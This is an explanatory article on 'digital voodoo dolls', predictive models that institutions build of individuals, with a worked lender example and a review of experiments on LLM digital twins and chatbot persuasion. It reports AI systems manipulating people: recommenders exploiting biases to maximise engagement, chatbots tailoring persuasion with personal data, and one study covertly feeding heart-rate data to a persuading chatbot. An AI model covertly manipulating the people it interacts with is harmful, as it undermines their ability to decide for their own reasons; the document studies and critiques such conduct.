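# "Digital voodoo dolls": predictive models of individuals and the risk of manipulation

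## What a digital voodoo doll is and how it is made

A digital voodoo doll is a predictive model of one person, which that person can neither see nor correct. An institution generates it from data about that person and many others. The term belongs to a wider debate about automated profiling, which concerns what banks, shops, online platforms and public offices can work out about people from the records they leave behind, and what that knowledge lets these institutions do. Slavkovik, Stachl and colleagues named and defined the concept in *Digital Voodoo Dolls* (2021), taking the metaphor from Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google.

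Marija Slavkovik of the University of Bergen wrote the paper with Clemens Stachl, then at Stanford, and Caroline Pitman and Jonathan Askonas, then at the Catholic University of America. They presented it in May 2021 at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), where it was number 262 in the programme for AIES's *Poster session 5* (2021). Stachl researches the technique himself. His profile page at the University of St. Gallen lists the use of machine learning to recognise personality traits from digital footprints among his research subjects.

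"Digital Voodoo Dolls" starts from the premise that a government office, a company or a service cannot deal directly with a person, so it deals with a model, a set of recorded facts that stands in for the person when a decision comes up. A tax office works from a return, and a bank works from an account history. Even a clerk who talks with an applicant for half an hour ends by filling in a form, and the rest of the office acts on the form. Models in this sense existed long before computers, for example in parish registers that recorded facts about villagers.

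Institutions now have far more data from which to build models of individuals. People leave digital traces whenever they use devices and services, including clicks, locations, purchases, messages and the hours when a phone is in use. Most of these records are by-products of something else, such as delivering a parcel or showing a map. Data brokers, which are companies that collect or buy personal data and sell it on, can join records from different places by matching an e-mail address, a phone number or a handset's advertising identifier. A shop can thus learn things about its customers that they never told it. Surveillance scholars have an older term, "data double", for the picture of a person that such records form, and a digital voodoo doll adds predictions about that person.

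### From traces to a doll

In their conference poster, Slavkovik and colleagues define a digital voodoo doll as a "dynamically generated digital information construct that models a person and their intentions". Intentions cover what someone is about to do or choose, which no record contains yet, so the institution has to estimate them with a prediction model. This is a program that takes in facts about a person and returns an estimate of a trait or a future choice. It is first trained on data about many people whose trait or choice is already known.

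To build a digital voodoo doll, an institution, or a firm working for it, first gathers data about other people. It collects their features, which are recorded facts in a form that a program can use, such as age, phone model, or number of visits in the past week. It also records the outcome of interest, such as who bought, who repaid, or who clicked. The features and outcomes make up a training set, a large table with a row for each person. A fitting procedure searches for the weights that best reproduce the outcomes in that table. The person whom the institution wants to model may not appear in the table at all. The program then receives her features and returns a prediction. The doll consists of her features and that prediction. If the fitting procedure yields a function f, and x is the list of her features, the doll is the pair (x, f(x)).

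The institution computes the doll on demand, when a page loads or an application arrives, and need not keep it afterwards. The example on the poster is a possible customer. The institution calculates how this person is likely to behave, then offers one type of service or another, or refuses service.

Such decisions are part of choice architecture (also called "option architecture"), which is the way someone selects, orders and presents options to a person. Examples include a website that lists the most expensive plan first and preselects it, and a canteen that puts fruit at eye level. Nudging means steering people this way while leaving every option open to them. It gradually becomes manipulation when the influence is covert and exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. A doll can be used for either purpose, because it provides an estimate of how a particular person will respond,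 and whoever holds it decides how to use that estimate.

Slavkovik and colleagues describe how an institution can model someone with no history at its service, using the person's device and location and the behaviour of similar users. A first visit to a website reveals the browser and operating system, the language setting, a rough location from the internet address, and the time of day. The program can compare the visitor with earlier visitors who had similar details, and use what they went on to do to fill in what it doesn't know. The estimate will usually be cruder than one based on years of purchases, though each further click can improve it. Engineers who build recommendation systems call the difficulty of modelling new users the cold-start problem, and they have worked on it for a long time.

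### An invented lender

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a lender wants to estimate how likely a visitor to its website is to accept a costly short-term loan. It fits a logistic model, a standard statistical tool for yes-or-no outcomes, to records of 100,000 earlier visitors. The model adds up a score s and converts it into a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

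The fitting procedure returns a constant of −2 and three weights. The score rises by 1.2 if the visitor browses late at night, by 0.8 if she has a cheap phone, and by 1.5 if she has recently searched for loans. A visitor with none of these features scores −2, a probability of about 0.12. Loan searches alone bring the score to −0.5 and the probability to about 0.38. Now a woman opens the site with all three features:

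−2 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 1.5 = 1.5, which gives p ≈ 0.82.

Her doll consists of three facts and that number. The lender can use it to put the costly loan at the top of her screen and a cheaper one two pages further on, and she sees no sign that the loans were arranged this way for her.

Even if the lender's model is well calibrated, about 18 in every 100 visitors with her score will turn the loan down, and she may be one of them. The paper describes the doll as "high-fidelity", but no step in making it guarantees accuracy. A lender with bad data and careless analysts would make a doll by the same steps, and might act on it with the same confidence.

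Suppose the woman invokes a legal right to erasure, and the lender deletes its record of her. The constant and the three weights remain, because the lender learned them from other people. The model doesn't change if she was not among the 100,000 earlier visitors, and even if she was, refitting it without her single row would hardly move the weights. A week later she comes back at midnight, on the same phone, after another search for loans. The program adds the same numbers, and the result is again 1.5 and 0.82. Slavkovik and colleagues conclude that a doll cannot really be deleted, and this example supports that conclusion, at least for someone whose traces stay the same and remain visible to the lender.

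Correction is difficult for a different reason. Perhaps she searched for loans on behalf of her brother. It is still true that she searched, that she owns a cheap phone, and that it was late. Only the inference is wrong, so she has no false entry in her record to point to.

### How the doll differs from older models

Slavkovik and colleagues compare the doll with five other models that institutions use. The simplest is the identifying model, which holds just enough information to distinguish one person from everyone else, as a name, a birth date and a national identity number do together. Typically a public authority creates it, it lasts for decades, and the person can have mistakes corrected by applying to the office that keeps it. Anyone can open a user account with a service, often under an invented name, edit the details at will and close it again, and one person may have several. A verified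 account is one that someone has checked against the holder's real identity, so the holder gives up some of that freedom in return for being believed.

The user model and the look-alike model, which the poster compares with the doll, resemble it more closely because both are based on behaviour. A streaming service or a shop builds a user model of a person's tastes and habits so that it can personalise, that is, adapt its messages, offers or services to that person. Advertisers use look-alike models. A company supplies a list of its existing customers, and a platform works out which characteristics they share and shows the company's advertisement to other people with those characteristics.

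| Model | Person–institution relationship | Who can edit it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| User model | many-to-many | institution or person | personalisation |
| Look-alike model | many-to-one | institution or person | targeted content |
| Digital voodoo doll | one-to-one | no one | nudging, choice architecture |

The relationship column needs some explanation. One person has user models at many services, and when a household shares a login, one user model combines several people. A look-alike pattern represents many people, whom the advertiser has no interest in telling apart, while a digital voodoo doll represents only one person.

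The one-to-one entry seems to conflict with how a doll is made, because two people with identical features will receive identical predictions. The invented lender's three yes-or-no features sort its visitors into only eight groups, so its "dolls" are hardly more individual than a look-alike audience. Thirty-three such features would allow about 8.6 billion combinations, more than the number of people alive. Real features overlap a good deal (people with expensive phones also tend to live in expensive districts), so a company would need more than 33 to single everyone out, but a large platform can easily have thousands. The difference between a look-alike model and a doll is therefore one of degree, and depends on how close the features come to singling out one person.

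"No one" in the editing column also needs a qualification. The lender's analysts can change a weight or drop the phone from the model, and a manager can overrule a score. But they cannot open this woman's doll and alter a line, as they could with an account. If they change the weight on cheap phones, they change the prediction for every visitor who has one. The woman herself cannot edit the doll at all, because she has no access to the weights, the other people's data or the result.

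A doll also differs from an account in how long it lasts and who can create or delete it. An account lasts until its holder or the service closes it. A doll may last less than a second, but it is harder to get rid of because the fitted model and a steady supply of new traces remain available to produce it again. The woman also doesn't decide to create the doll, as she would decide to create an account by signing up.

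### Emergence and prediction

Slavkovik and colleagues pick emergence and prediction from these contrasts as the doll's distinctive features. They call a doll emergent because it arises from combining things that different parties produced for different reasons, so it has no single maker. For example, a phone manufacturer designed the handset that reports its own model name, a search engine logged the queries, a broker bundled and sold them, strangers supplied the outcomes in the training set, and a software firm may have written the fitting procedure. Prediction means that the doll goes beyond recording what a person has done and estimates what she is likely to do next.

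The lender example does not fit the idea of emergence perfectly, because its analysts chose the three features and fitted the weights, so someone can be held to account for the model. But they never decided to model this particular woman. A program did that when she opened the page, using inputs that came mostly from elsewhere. If she wanted to complain, she would find several parties that had each contributed a part, but none that had set out to model her. Other models also make predictions. A streaming service's user model, for example, forecasts what its subscribers will want to watch. A digital voodoo doll differs in combining a forecast about one person with that person's complete lack of control over it.

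Digital voodoo dolls are related to mimetic models but differ in their output and training data. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) discusses algorithms that learn from one individual's data and then simulate how that person would act in new situations. The clearest example is chess, where researchers have trained programs to play like particular players, and a fairly small sample of a player's past games can be enough. A mimetic model produces behaviour and can respond to the people who interact with it, whereas a doll, as Slavkovik and colleagues define it, produces an estimate for an institution to act on. A mimetic model of a chess player also learns from that player's own games, while a doll's weights are learned from many people's data.

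Mimetic models and digital voodoo dolls also differ in who can operate them. McIlroy-Young and colleagues distinguish a mimetic model's target from its creator, its operator and the party who interacts with it. One person can be both target and operator, such as someone who has a model of herself answer her e-mail. The subject of a digital voodoo doll cannot be its operator, because her lack of control is part of the definition. The two concepts are closer when a mimetic model is used for rehearsal. McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine a job applicant who practises dozens of times on a model of the interviewer to find the answers that appeal most. If a company rehearsed its sales pitch on a model of a customer without the customer's knowledge, the model would serve much the same purpose as a doll, but with far more detail than three features and a number.

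### A concept without a count

*Digital Voodoo Dolls* is a conceptual paper that defines a type of model, compares it with others and discusses the ethics. It reports no data, which is not a problem for a definition. But it also argues that such models exist, and only data can show how many institutions use them, for which decisions, and how accurate the models are. The authors acknowledged this by promising a study of how common digital voodoo dolls are.

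That study does not seem to have appeared. Two of the four authors later published together on a related subject. The computer science bibliography dblp lists a 2023 paper by Inga Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl, *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities*, whose title suggests an ethical argument more than a survey of institutions. A year after *Digital Voodoo Dolls*, McIlroy-Young and colleagues presented work on a similar subject at the same conference, but did not include the paper among their 114 references. One omission is weak evidence, but it suggests that the name had not caught on even among researchers with good reason to use it.

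## The case that these models are a new danger, and the case against

Slavkovik and colleagues argue that an institution acting on a digital voodoo doll has power over someone to whom it is not accountable, because that person has lost the usual ways of objecting. This ethical objection does not depend on how many dolls exist.

### The argument from lost control

The case that these models are a new danger starts with consent. A person can read the terms before opening an account and decide against it, but nobody asks her permission before building a digital voodoo doll of her. Withholding her data helps little, because the program can model even a first-time visitor from other people's records.

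She also cannot find errors. To contest a decision, she would have to know that a program had made a prediction about her, what it predicted and which facts it used. The woman who searched for loans for her brother sees only a web page with a loan at the top, and has no reason to suspect a mistake. The lender may not find it either, because it learns which borrowers fail to repay but never which refused applicants would have repaid.

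Slavkovik and colleagues compare the doll with a building full of sensors. A person who dislikes the monitoring can walk out of the building, whereas a borrower can't easily escape the doll. She can stay away from any one lender's website, but she doesn't know which lenders use dolls, and giving up banks, shops and phones altogether would be far harder than leaving a building.

Computer scientists have developed technical safeguards for people whose data they analyse, and Slavkovik and colleagues argue that these protect the wrong people. The best known is differential privacy. An analyst adds random noise to a calculation, so that the result would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's record. Formally, a randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two tables D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of results S,

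P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about a tenth of its original value. Anyone who studies the fitted weights will learn very little about whether a particular person was in the table.

Suppose the invented lender fits its model this way, and the noise moves the constant from −2 to −2.02 and the three weights to 1.21, 0.79 and 1.48. The woman's score falls from 1.5 to 1.46, and her probability of taking the costly loan falls from 0.82 to 0.81. The earlier visitors have gained some privacy, but her doll is practically the same. In a variant called local differential privacy, her phone would add noise to her traces before the lender received them. That would make her doll less accurate, but only if the lender agreed to work with noisy data.

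Measures of group fairness have a similar gap. They compare averages, such as the rates at which a lender wrongly refuses women and men. If 1,000 women and 1,000 men would all repay and a lender refuses 100 of each, its error rates are equal and it passes the test, but 200 people are wrongly denied loans. Researchers have also proposed individual fairness, the rule that a system should treat similar people similarly. An applicant can't check whether a lender follows this rule unless she can see how it treated people like her.

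Slavkovik and colleagues see a risk even in explanations. If the lender told the woman that browsing at midnight had brought her a worse offer, she might start looking for credit at noon, and the explanation would have steered her. Such steering is not always bad, since someone who learns that missed payments count against her has a good reason to pay on time, with or without a model. But browsing at midnight harms nobody, and the lender counts it only because it correlated with a certain outcome in other people's records.

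These premises make a reasonable case that the institution is unaccountable. They do not show that it can make the woman do anything.

### Harris and McNamee on control

Tristan Harris made that further claim to the US Senate Commerce Committee in 2019. He said that when someone presses play on a YouTube video, YouTube activates a "voodoo doll-like model" of that person. Past clicks, likes and views, which he compared to hair and nail clippings, make the model behave like the person. In his account, YouTube then tests millions of videos on the model to predict which ones will keep the person watching.

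The lender's function f took only the visitor's features x. The doll Harris describes also takes a stimulus v, here a video, and returns a prediction f(x, v), such as the number of minutes watched. The platform can compare the predictions for many videos and show the one with the highest. If the model predicts that a man will watch four minutes of a cooking video and eleven minutes of a video about a conspiracy, the platform can show him the second one next without any explanation of why it appeals to him.

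Harris compares this to a card trick. The spectator feels free to pick any card, but the magician has used knowledge of how minds work to influence the outcome beforehand. Harris concludes that a platform's relationship with its users resembles that of a therapist or lawyer with a client, and that the law should impose similar duties of loyalty on platforms.

Roger McNamee, a technology investor who wrote *Zucked*, a book critical of Facebook, credits Harris with the image. In his opening statement to a Canadian parliamentary committee in May 2019, McNamee said that Google and Facebook build a "data voodoo doll" of every consumer, which they use to give marketers "perfect information" and to manipulate what consumers choose (Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2019). In remarks that openparliament.ca reproduces, he said the company predicts what a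 person will do from what people with common characteristics have done. It then manipulates the person's behaviour "by controlling the menu", which means deciding what the person gets to choose from.

Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, described a commercial motive for this step to the same committee. She said companies had found that the most predictive data came from intervening in people's behaviour. A firm that has sold a forecast can push people towards the predicted outcome instead of improving the forecast.

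Harris and McNamee were campaigning for regulation, and their evidence does not fully support their conclusions. Harris cited a YouTube executive's statement that recommendations drive 70% of the site's traffic. That figure shows that people often watch what YouTube recommends, but it does not measure what they would have watched otherwise or whether they regretted it. "Perfect information" is an exaggeration, since even a well-calibrated model is wrong about some people.

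Slavkovik and colleagues adopted the metaphor but say little about this mechanism. They assert the danger of manipulation without giving evidence for it.

### What counts as manipulation

Whether a doll is a tool of manipulation depends partly on the definition of manipulation. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision-making by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision.

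Their definition separates manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers reasons that a person can weigh, and from coercion, which removes options until only one makes sense. Persuasion and coercion are usually open, so the person knows that someone is trying to influence her. Deception is a form of manipulation, because planting a false belief is one way of influencing someone covertly. Among nudges, Susser and colleagues do not count a nutrition label as manipulative, but they think that placing healthy food at eye level plausibly is, since it relies on a bias and works without the diner's awareness. They add that such manipulation may still be justified, though they think manipulation always does some harm, even when it leaves the person healthier or richer, because it interferes with her ability to decide for her own reasons.

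*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows how hard such a definition is to apply when a program does the influencing, especially the part about intent. A recommender system trained only to maximise engagement may learn to draw users into a long video series because people dislike abandoning something they have already spent time on, even though nobody planned to exploit that tendency. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system has intent if one can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect an objective, but acknowledge that researchers disagree on how to test for this. They also cite a looser standard from the philosopher Marcia Baron, who requires only that the manipulator pursue an aim and be reckless about the means.

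Covertness is hard to measure too. Most people know that a program ranks their feed, but few know how, and it is unclear whether that makes its influence covert. Researchers who ask users whether a system changed their behaviour may prompt them to answer yes. To establish harm, a researcher has to estimate how the person would have changed without the system and judge which changes are bad. For example, a program that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn more is designed to influence them, but they may have asked for that influence.

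### A credit score, a ranked feed and a tailored argument

A lender that uses a credit score to refuse a loan or set its price is not manipulating the applicant, under the definition that Susser and colleagues give. The lender's decision limits what she can have, perhaps unfairly, but does not interfere with how she decides. By the same definition, the poster's own example of a doll, in which a company varies or refuses a service, is not manipulation either.

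The same score becomes a means of manipulation when the lender uses it to arrange her screen. In this invented example, the lender deliberately lists the expensive loan first, and she cannot tell. This works because people tend to take the first option, especially when they are tired or worried about money. Susser and colleagues mention a similar case, in which banks aim advertisements for high-interest loans at people in financial desperation.

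A ranked feed is harder to classify. If it puts posts by close friends first, it exploits no weakness. But if the ranking program has learned that a particular man keeps scrolling when he is lonely, and shows him more of the same material on those evenings, the influence is covert and exploits a weakness specific to him. Whether it is also intentional depends on whether recklessness by the engineers, or planning by the program, counts as intent.

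If a platform controls the menu, in McNamee's sense, by leaving options out, it is also unclear whether it is coercing users or manipulating them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a search engine could be exercising coercive power when it hides results from a user who relies on it. But coercion is normally open, and this user doesn't know that anything is missing. If the company wants her to believe that the list is complete, "deception" is probably a better word than "coercion", and her choice is manipulated even if she chooses sensibly among the results she has.

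It matters why the institution chose a tailored argument. A car dealer who tells a parent about child seats and a commuter about fuel costs is giving each of them a relevant reason. Susser and colleagues contrast an informational advertisement for a doctor on a health website with an advertisement for a psychiatrist that is shown only to people the advertiser suspects are depressed, at the hours when they are likely to feel worst. They would condemn the second advertisement as manipulative even if every word in it were true.

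More recent definitions would classify some of these cases differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, which would cover many ranked feeds whether or not they exploited a weakness. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which classifies emotional manipulation by chatbots, lists hiddenness, exploitation of vulnerabilities and targeting as separate features and does not require all three. Whether dolls are widely used to manipulate people can therefore depend on the definition.

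### How much of this is new

Scholars had described much of the idea of a digital voodoo doll before it had this name. Roger Clarke, an Australian consultant and researcher, used the term "digital persona" for a model of an individual built by collecting, storing and analysing data about that person. In *Computer Matching and Digital Identity* (1993), he already called surveillance through such models an economically efficient means of controlling the behaviour of individuals and societies. In *The Digital Persona and its Application to Data Surveillance* (1994), he warned that the persona might be demeaning and socially dangerous.

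The term "data double" comes from Haggerty and Ericson's *The surveillant assemblage* (2000), which describes how separate surveillance systems converge, turn people into flows of data and reassemble the flows as doubles that institutions can target for intervention. "Algorithmic identity", also an established term, covers categories such as sex or age group that software assigns to people based on their behaviour. Slavkovik and colleagues accept that their concept partly builds on these earlier ones, since they call the digital voodoo doll a special class of data double.

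The concept of the doll may also share the older concept's faults. Abbey and Akbari (2025) object that Haggerty and Ericson's abstraction hides how unevenly surveillance affects different people. A definition of the doll that covers everyone with a phone also hides these differences. An offer of a costly loan at the top of the screen is a nuisance to a visitor with savings but possibly a serious danger to one who is behind on her rent.

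The lack of consent is not new either. Parish priests registered births without the child's consent, and police forces and employers kept files that their subjects never saw. Unlike those records, the doll forecasts one person's next choice on demand, with no file to inspect, but this difference is narrower than the claim that the doll is a new kind of danger.

Still, an old danger can grow when manipulation becomes easier. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher Joel Rudinow, who observed in 1978 that people conceal their weaknesses, and that few would-be manipulators know many people well enough to exploit them. In their view, digital surveillance has removed that limit. If they are right, the risk has grown a great deal since Clarke wrote, even though the concept has changed little.

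### Whether the person can change the doll

Slavkovik and colleagues are inconsistent about who can change a doll. They write that no one can edit it and also that its creator can, though both can be true if the creator edits only the prediction model. Their statements about the person it represents are harder to reconcile. They say in one place that she can change the doll through lasting new behaviour, in another that she can do so only by changing the past, and in a third that she can use obfuscation, which means adding false or misleading traces.

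The invented lender shows how each of these could be true of some doll. Its model counts recent loan searches, so if the woman stops searching for long enough, her score drops from 1.5 to 0 and her probability from 0.82 to 0.5. In that case, new behaviour is enough to change the prediction. If the model instead counted whether she had ever searched for a loan, the 1.5 points would be permanent, and she could have avoided them only by never having searched. If she made the same search by day on a borrowed expensive phone, the model would return a probability of 0.38, although nothing about her finances had changed.

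A person influences her doll whenever she uses her phone, so the claim that it is completely beyond her influence is too strong. But she doesn't know the model's weights, so she can't tell which change in her behavior would improve her offer, and a change meant to help might make it worse. The argument about accountability requires only that she can't predict these effects.

### When the model is wrong and when it is right

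A more serious problem is that Slavkovik and colleagues conflate two harms that depend on opposite conditions. Their complaint about errors that nobody can find concerns unjust treatment, which requires the model to be wrong, as when a lender misjudges a reliable borrower and turns her away. Manipulation with a doll requires the model to be right, at least about how the person will respond. If the lender wrongly thinks the woman is desperate for cash when she was only helping her brother, the costly loan at the top of her screen will probably not tempt her.

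*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), on robots that adapt to their users, draws a related distinction between biased user modelling, which concerns how a system represents people, and manipulation, which concerns how it uses personalised behaviour to influence them. The paper adds that a biased model can lead to manipulation, and that a user's responses become data for the system and can reinforce its original assumptions. One doll can therefore do both kinds of harm, as when a lender overestimates the risk that a woman won't repay, and charges her too much, while correctly predicting that she will take whichever loan comes first.

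An accurate model can be unjust in other ways, for example if a shop correctly predicts that a customer has no alternative and charges her more. The injustice there lies in how the shop uses the prediction, and finding errors in the model would not help her.

The distinction affects what a person should want. If the woman could tell the lender about her brother, she would correct a false inference and perhaps get a fairer price, but she would also give the lender a more accurate model of her, which it could use the next time she really did need money.

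## Whether knowing more about a person gives power over them

Researchers have tested how accurate models of individuals can be, first with social media data and more recently with chatbots.

### How well a program can predict one person

In an early test described in *Toward Psychoinformatics*, Kosinski and colleagues used Facebook Likes to predict the ethnicity, sexuality or political attitudes of more than 58,000 users, and were right in over 80% of cases. Personality was harder to predict. Predictions of the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion, correlated with people's questionnaire scores at 0.29 to 0.43, and records of smartphone calls gave similar correlations. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so a correlation of 0.40 leaves 84% of the variation between people unexplained.

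Researchers build "digital twins", which are large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that answer questions as a particular person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a benchmark of 2,058 Americans who answered hundreds of questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and prices. Twins based on these answers predicted individual responses with an accuracy of about 0.72. People do not always give the same answers when asked again, and relative to people's own consistency the twins scored 0.88. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports a similar figure, 86% of people's own consistency, for twins that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built from interviews and surveys in 2024.

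These figures look less impressive when compared with a baseline. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) used a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, on which random answers scored 0.629. Twins with a full personal profile scored 0.748, and twins with only demographic facts scored 0.746, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of what the twins got right was therefore true of people with the same demographics, and the detailed personal data added almost nothing.

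*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found much the same for personality questionnaires. Many of the models it tested predicted scores close to the population average. This keeps the typical error low, because most people are near the average, but it means the models have learned little about any particular person. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was the clearest exception, and only for some traits.

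Harris's version of the doll predicts how a person will react to a particular stimulus. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and give an award to any comment that changes their mind. The paper's program searched a user's earlier posts, wrote a short profile and predicted which comments would succeed. Its score is how often it ranks a comment that changed the user's mind above one that did not, so guessing would give 50%. One large model scored 65.4% without the user's history and 68.3% with it, but a second model, GPT-4o mini, did slightly worse with the history than without it.

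*The Hidden Puppet Master* also found that personal profiles did little to improve predictions of how much a chatbot would change people's views. In the study, 1,035 people rated their agreement with a statement before and after talking to a chatbot. Four language models then read the conversations and estimated how much each person's rating had changed. Their estimates correlated with the real changes at between 0.38 and 0.46. Adding each person's demographics and personality scores raised one model's correlation from 0.38 to 0.42 and barely changed the other three.

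### Predicting a choice and changing it

Even a very accurate forecast of what someone will do may be useless for influencing her. The invented lender's model estimates the probability that a visitor with features x will accept the costly loan. To influence visitors, the lender needs to know what difference its own action makes:

τ(x) = P(accepts | costly loan listed first, x) − P(accepts | costly loan listed second, x).

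Suppose the woman with all three features accepts the costly loan with probability 0.82 if it is listed first and 0.80 if it is listed second, so her τ is 0.02. A visitor whose only feature is a recent search for loans might accept with probabilities 0.38 and 0.18, so his τ is 0.20. The woman is far more likely to take the loan, but the order of the list has ten times as much effect on him.

The lender can never observe τ for one person, because each visitor sees only one order at a time. It can estimate the average τ by randomly showing one of the two orders to each of many similar visitors and comparing the results. Experiments on personalised persuasion use the same method. Researchers give a chatbot personal data about some participants and not others, then compare how much the two groups' views change.

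### What personal data adds to an argument

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The model tried to move them towards a position the researchers set in advance.

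Hackenburg and colleagues personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to put the participant's initial rating and written reasons into the model's instructions. Another was to train the model further on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political facts about each participant. The third was to train a separate program, called a reward model, to use all this information to predict which of several possible replies would persuade the participant most.

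The effect was 8.5 points without personalisation, and personalisation added an average of 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) across the three methods. None of them added more than 1 point. By comparison, instructing the model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points (1.84 to 2.75) over a plain instruction to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

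The reward model resembles the process that Harris attributed to YouTube. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one it predicted would have the greatest effect. Without using any profile of the participant, this method added 2.32 points for freely available models, but only 0.63 for commercial ones. So testing many messages on a predictive model works, at least for some systems, but knowing more about the individual added little.

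This conclusion has two limits. Every chatbot could read what its participant typed, including objections, so the experiment measured what a profile adds to a conversation. A profile might add more to an advertisement, which gets no reply. An average can also hide a susceptible minority. If personalisation moved 5% of people by 8.6 points and nobody else, the average gain would still be 0.43 points. An institution that could identify those people in advance would have much more influence over them than the average suggests.

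*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict this result. In the experiment, 900 people debated a topic with either another person or GPT-4, and some of these opponents received sociodemographic data about them. When GPT-4 had the data, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent's side were 81.2% higher than with human opponents who had no data. Where the two differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 with the data was more persuasive 64.4% of the time.

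That comparison changes two things at once, because a machine replaces the human opponent and also receives the data. GPT-4 without the data also beat humans, though by less, and the study's 2024 preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, reports that this smaller advantage could easily be chance (p = 0.31). Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the effect of personalisation. The journal article originally reported this difference as significant (p = 0.04), but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found a calculation error and replaced that figure in an *Author Correction* in September 2026. The odds were 48.7% higher with the data, but the interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6% and p is 0.07.

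An interval that wide is compatible with no effect and with a very large one. The experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues was much bigger and gave a far narrower interval, so it is the better guide to how much personal data helps in political conversations. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no overall difference between models and human persuaders across 12 estimates. It can't yet settle whether personalisation helps, because only one of those estimates involved personalisation, and it came from Salvi and colleagues.

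### Personality, background and heartbeat

These experiments may have used the wrong kind of data, since age and party may matter less than what frightens or flatters a person. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), ChatGPT wrote messages to match people's psychological traits, such as extraversion or moral values, and these messages shaped attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health. Later experiments have had less consistent results.

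Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people to judge a fictional city's budget for flood barriers. Participants read expert advice and then talked to an assistant that argued against it. Some versions of the assistant related their arguments to the participant's job, studies or hobbies. When the assistant's tone was neutral, this tailoring made it about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale. An assistant that was both tailored and warm, with praise and emojis, was about as persuasive as one that was neither. With every version, more than half of the participants who had first approved the budget went on to reject it. The tailoring changed only the wording, whereas a manipulator with a good model of each person would also choose different arguments for different people.

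Yazan and colleagues also describe how easily researchers can credit personalisation with effects it doesn't have. In three political experiments by Lin and colleagues, every chatbot had personal information, and personalisation appeared to be the most effective strategy in a later analysis. A fourth experiment added a group whose chatbot did not personalise, and the advantage was no longer significant.

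Charitable giving is a better test in one respect, because participants give up real money, though only a little. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people appeals from six charities and let them donate a ten-cent bonus. They sorted participants into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity, then showed them appeals written either for their own group or for a different one. In the first experiment, with 658 people, appeals written for the wrong group did worse, which suggests that using a bad model can make a persuader less effective. In the second, with 642 people, personalisation helped. Because the method used only 24 groups, it is closer to look-alike advertising than to a predictive model of an individual.

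The most striking result comes from the smallest experiment, *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), in which 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset while a chatbot argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the headset sent their heart rate and pupil size to the chatbot, at first without their knowledge. Participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with this data (53%) and 12 of 46 without it (26%).

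When the researchers switched the sensing off, they also removed the instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it. A chatbot with those instructions might persuade better even if its readings were meaningless. With sensing on, 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without it, so participants may have responded to a more assertive style. An experiment that kept the instructions but supplied another person's heartbeat would separate these explanations. Until someone runs one, the result is a good reason to study bodily signals but weak evidence that they give a chatbot power over people.

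### Longer contact and hidden aims

A doll might become more useful as an institution learns more about someone. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied 992 people who asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire about the person, and a third had neither. People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, but equally with all three versions. In a test of over-reliance, neither kind of personal data made people accept more of the chatbot's impossible suggestions.

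After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot said they were less inclined to follow its advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find a chatbot intrusive if it seems to know too much too soon. But the version with memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so its different instructions may be the cause. In exploratory analyses, however, people whose chatbot had memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, and the number of personal details they revealed grew faster from day to day. If the second result is confirmed, memory could help an institution collect the data for a better model, even if it does little to increase persuasion at first.

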